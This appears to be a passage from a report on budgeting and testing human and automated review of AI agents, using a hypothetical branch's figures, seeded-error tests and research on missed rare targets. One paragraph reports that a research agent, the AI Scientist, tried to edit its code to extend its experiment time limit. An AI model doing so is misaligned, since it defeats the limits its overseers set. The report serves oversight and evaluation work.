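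When the IAASB consulted on the new standard, the accounting firm PwC supported a risk-based approach but argued that the draft removed the old framework for deciding where to work without providing an equivalent. A manager who relies on judgement alone can find reasons to keep reading the plans, so a simple minimum would help, such as checking every component at least once a quarter, whatever its estimated value. The standard is a useful precedent for how to organise the choice, but its adoption isn't evidence that auditors now catch more errors.

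### Limiting what a component can do

Limiting what a component can do reduces losses even from errors that no reviewer notices. At the branch, errors from connector changes cost an expected $1,000 a week before any review (5 percent of $20,000). If making the connector read-only cuts the cost of an error to $2,000, the expected loss falls to $100 a week. That saves $900 a week, compared with $500 from the weekly check. Even if the branch then has to pay a clerk $300 a week to place the orders by hand, it still saves $600. The check would now be worth only $50 an hour, so the manager could use that hour for random checks and keep reading all the outputs.

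Limits also suit components that nobody can inspect, such as a connector whose vendor won't share its logs, because more review time doesn't help there. Similarly, auditors must refuse a job, or withdraw from it where the law allows, if a group's management restricts access so severely that they could not give an opinion on the accounts.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, list other limits, including restricted access to folders and outside services, caps on computing time or tool calls, and required approval before important actions. To set these limits, someone has to foresee what could go wrong. With too few, the agent has to guess what the user wants, but spelling out every detail can take so much work that delegating is no longer worthwhile.

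Passi and Singh also describe a limit that failed because the system could change it. The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, had a time limit for its experiments. When experiments ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The connector's permissions should therefore be set in the inventory program, where the agent can't change them, and not just in the agent's instructions.

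### Using an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can read everything, but it makes errors, and the budget should account for them. The automated action check described earlier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but those commands were blatant. On Turan's harder set, a language model could catch every dangerous action only by also stopping nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model did only slightly better. One person judged which actions were dangerous, so some of these errors may be disagreements with that person.

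The value of an automated reviewer depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the reviewer reads all the branch's subagent traces and, with the manager's help, catches 60 percent of the errors in them, which prevents an expected loss of $720 a week. The manager spends half an hour a week checking a random sample of the traces the reviewer passes and five minutes on each one it flags.

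| Flagged traces per week | Manager's hours | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | $720 |
| 30 | 3 | $240 |
| 60 | 5.5 | $131 |

With six flags a week, this would be the best use of time in the manager's budget. With 30, it is worth no more per hour than sampling the traces by hand, although it prevents twice as much loss in total. The manager shouldn't save time by dropping the half-hour sample, because it is the only direct evidence of what the automated reviewer misses. Similarly, in a group audit, other auditors may examine the subsidiaries, but the partner in charge remains responsible for the result.

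### Why a review budget can't be the whole answer

Passi and Singh mainly object to making the user the safety mechanism. Their report, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, accepts that AI agents will always need human oversight. But a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies often provide a pause button or an approval request without meeting these conditions. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

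Their fieldwork included a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The answer was within the accepted range, so the researchers found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked. A reviewer has practically no chance of detecting an error like this by reading the output, however many hours they spend.

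The same laboratory had a much quicker check for another task. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a researcher could glance at a plot of both and see whether the agent was analysing the right data. AI developers can create more checks like this. If a better display let the branch manager review all the subagent traces in one hour instead of six, with the same chance of detection, the value of that check would rise from $100 to $600 per hour of review, enough to include it in the budget.

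The branch's figures support the objection. Without any review, the expected weekly loss from all six components is $7,450. Doing every check in full would take 14 hours, more than twice the time the manager has, and would prevent $3,800 of that loss, or 51 percent. The rest would remain because no check in the table catches more than 60 percent of the errors it looks for. The branch can reduce it only with better checks, tighter limits or more reliable components.

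Passi and Singh's evidence comes from interviews and a few detailed cases, so it can't establish how often human review fails. Their advice doesn't depend on that rate. Companies should decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or order its work redone, and should give those people the time and expertise to do so. Companies should also make access to a vendor's logs a condition of using its product.

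A budget can make this division of responsibility explicit. With six hours of review, the branch still has an expected loss of $4,650 a week. Whoever decided on six hours should sign off on that figure, because the manager can only choose how to use the time.

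## Testing whether the budget works

The American branch's budget assumes that the manager finds 60 percent of the errors in memory and 40 percent of those in the final outputs, but nobody has measured either figure. If the true figure for memory is 20 percent, the weekly check prevents $400 in losses instead of $1,200, and the manager's timesheet wouldn't show the difference. Many other companies may not know how many errors their reviewers find. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

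### Four measures of review

Hours logged and approvals given don't depend on whether the reviewer found anything. In the class-schedule task described earlier, participants spent almost nine minutes on average, and 11 of 12 failed to resolve the defect. Four other measures are more useful if the company records them separately for each component:

| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
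| Time since last review | Days since a person last opened the full record | Opening a record isn't reading it |
| Share sampled | Records checked, divided by records produced | A careless check counts as much as a good one |
| Catch rate | Errors the reviewer reported, divided by known errors in the records they opened | Real errors may be harder to find than the known ones |
| Delay before detection | Time from when an error became visible until somebody reported it | Errors that nobody finds have no delay |

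The first two come from ordinary logs. The share of all errors that review finds is the share of work sampled multiplied by the catch rate. The right share to sample differs between systems. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which two systems had almost the same accuracy, but people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

Measuring the catch rate requires known errors, which usually means planting them. Planted errors also solve the problem with delays, because the company knows how many there were. Suppose it plants ten and the manager finds four of them, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 days. The average delay is three days, but that leaves out the six errors the manager didn't find, so "40 percent found within a week" is a better summary.

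### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known, harmless error that a company plants to measure whether reviewers catch it. At the branch, a colleague who doesn't review the system could run the test:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Past mistakes are the best source, such as last month's stock figures or an estimated price that looks like a quote. Each component needs several kinds, including omissions.
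2. **Place them safely.** They belong in the copy that the manager reviews, never in live memory or the order queue, where they could affect real purchases.
3. **Leave most records unaltered.** The colleague also counts how often the manager reports an error in a good record. Irregular gaps between planted errors help, since people may be more careful just after seeing a failure.
4. **Record who reports each error, when, and during which check.** Noticing an error and correcting it are separate entries.
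5. **Remove every planted error on a fixed date**, whether or not anyone found it, and show the manager the ones they missed.
6. **Report the counts by component.** Catching 18 of 20 errors in final outputs and 1 of 5 in memory makes 76 percent overall, which hides the failure in memory.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the manager misses each error with probability m, independently, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when

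m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still have a miss rate of up to about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. When a reviewer misses none, dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Errors planted, all caught | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

At one planted error a week in each component, the branch would need 30 weeks to plant 30 in each, but it can detect a serious failure much sooner. A manager who catches 60 percent of the errors in memory on average would catch two or fewer out of ten only about 1 percent of the time, so a result that bad would be enough to reject the budget's estimate.

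### Why people miss rare errors more often

These calculations account only for random variation. They also assume that people find planted errors as often as real ones, which may be wrong if real errors are rarer.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a similar experiment in which 20 people looked for a tool among other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

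| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. When people could correct their answers, the remaining rise from 4 to 10 percent was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in harder searches, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect.

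Evidence from professionals is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study by Gur and colleagues (2003) that found no significant effect of rarity, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found one among breast cancer specialists. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30 percent of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12 percent of the same cancers when cancer was common among the cases they read.

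People may also miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are fairly common. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examines a very large set of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A manager who often finds wrong prices could still overlook the one bad delivery rule of the year.

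The best remedy for missed rare targets depends on why people miss them, which researchers still dispute. If people answer too fast, an undo button should help. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, which would be a reason to give people breaks.

A second reviewer may not help much if both expect to find nothing. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of them, and majority votes missed more as voters were added. Voting improves accuracy only when the typical voter is right more than half the time. For rare errors, the branch would do better to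 investigate whenever either of two reviewers objects.

These studies all used pictures, and most of the laboratory searches took seconds. The closest match in an AI system is probably an approval request, which people also tend to answer in seconds. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that errors from rushing explain much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The same doubt applies to a recommendation that takes five minutes to read.

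Because of the rarity effect, a seeded-error test can overstate the manager's usual catch rate. If one recommendation in 100 has a serious error and the colleague plants one in every ten, the manager sees errors about eleven times as often as before and may catch a larger share of them. Planting fewer errors gives a more realistic catch rate, but the test takes longer.

### Artificial weapons at airports

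Airports deal with this dilemma by testing screeners continuously. Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

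The system probably helps, but the public evidence is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system may differ in other ways, and Becker and colleagues note that performance data on it are classified.

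Screeners at the one European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88 percent of the artificial threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95 percent of targets. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but the gap is a reason not to assume that screeners find real threats as often as planted ones.

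Screeners can also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the artificial images and, after adjusting for the mix of images, found that 34 percent had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with bags. At the branch, planted notes might stand out because their dates have a different format or because they always appear on Mondays.

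### More alert, or only more suspicious?

Planted errors can direct attention as well as increase it. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters and added 50 displays with a known target. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In a further experiment, one letter made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that letter but did not look at more shapes overall.

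People did not become significantly worse at finding the letter that was never planted, so the test did no clear harm. But it could give false reassurance. If a manager's planted errors are all wrong prices, the manager will probably get better at finding wrong prices, but the rising catch rate won't measure how well they find mistakes about delivery rules.

Another worry is that people who expect more errors may report more of them, whether or not they are real. Chen and Howe simulated breast screening with volunteers and added known targets, which raised the overall frequency of targets from 4 to 44 percent. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people who labelled blood cells on a commercial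 platform. When the share of cancerous cells among the images with known answers rose from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their task was so easy that false alarms were rare throughout.

Suppose that 5 of 100 recommendations contain an error. If planted errors raise the manager's catch rate from 60 to 75 percent and the false alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent, the manager finds 0.75 more errors and wrongly questions 7.6 more good recommendations. This is worthwhile if an error costs $2,500 and a false alarm takes ten minutes, but not if each false alarm stops an urgent order.

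### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for overseers to catch in their paper on AI oversight. If an overseer misses one, they suggest that the company give that person a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest testing the agent, for instance by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

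Other proposals look at how reviewers behave during ordinary work. A company could look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complicated. It could also record whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign is ambiguous, since a reviewer may read faster because of experience. Afterwards, auditors could check the agent's summaries against the raw logs.

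Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to change incentives by dropping targets for the volume of work, rewarding careful review, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. At the branch, somebody other than the buyer waiting for the pipettes would approve the order.

This position paper draws on research about automation and attention, but it reports no trial of these measures and calls for more empirical work. No published trial appears to have tested whether the measures make people better at overseeing AI agents.

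Several studies have planted errors in AI work to measure what people miss. In the tests with dangerous commands and hidden defects described earlier, people missed most of the planted errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), even though more than one draft in five had one.

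*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing a remedy. Eight machine-learning researchers received a paper written by an AI agent, with errors planted in it. Four of them could question AI audit agents, and the other four were told not to use any AI, so the comparison can't separate the value of audit agents from that of ordinary AI tools. The groups were also so small that even if all four people in one group caught a given error and only one in the other did, the difference would not be statistically significant.

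Automated reviewers need the same tests and are easier to study. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries that contained planted errors. When it could look up only one figure, it chose the faulty line to look up 32 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a random choice, and caught a third of the errors.

### What testing can cost

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that companies could reuse the data to judge employees. Once a measure becomes a target, people may also improve the number without improving the work. For example, if the manager earned a bonus for each planted error found, they would have a reason to look specifically for planted errors.

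Telling people about the test in advance should limit the damage to trust, and it need not spoil the test. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the added targets and their purpose, and the volunteers' behaviour still changed. The branch has only one manager, so the results can't be anonymous. The company should therefore agree beforehand that the results will affect the budget and the design of the checks but not the manager's pay.

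### Results that should change the budget

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Nobody has opened a component's record this quarter | Review a sample this week |
| The catch rate is far below the estimate | Correct the estimate and try a different check |
| The manager finds errors, but too late to prevent the loss | Check earlier, or delay the action until after the check |
| The manager catches one kind of error and misses another | Add a specific check for the missed kind |
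| False alarms rise and catches don't | Plant fewer errors and show the manager more good examples |

Relying on the budget formula alone can lead to the wrong response to a low catch rate. The branch assumed that its weekly check of connector changes catches 50 percent of errors, which made the hour it takes worth $500. Suppose the manager catches only 2 of 12 planted changes. If the true rate were 50 percent, two or fewer catches would occur only about 2 percent of the time. At the observed rate of 17 percent, the hour is worth $167, less than an hour spent on the subagent traces or the nightly job.

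Simply dropping the check would raise the expected loss due to connector changes from $833 to $1,000 a week. The manager should first try a better check, such as a side-by-side list of the old and new permissions. If that catches 8 of the next 12, the hour is worth about $667, more than any other in the budget. If it catches no more than before, the branch should make the connector read-only and spend the hour elsewhere.

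Real errors that the manager missed help show whether the planted errors are a good test. When a customer or supplier reports one, the colleague should add that kind of error to the test. If the manager catches most planted errors but outsiders keep finding real ones, the planted errors are too easy or of the wrong kind, and the budget should use a lower catch rate until the test improves.
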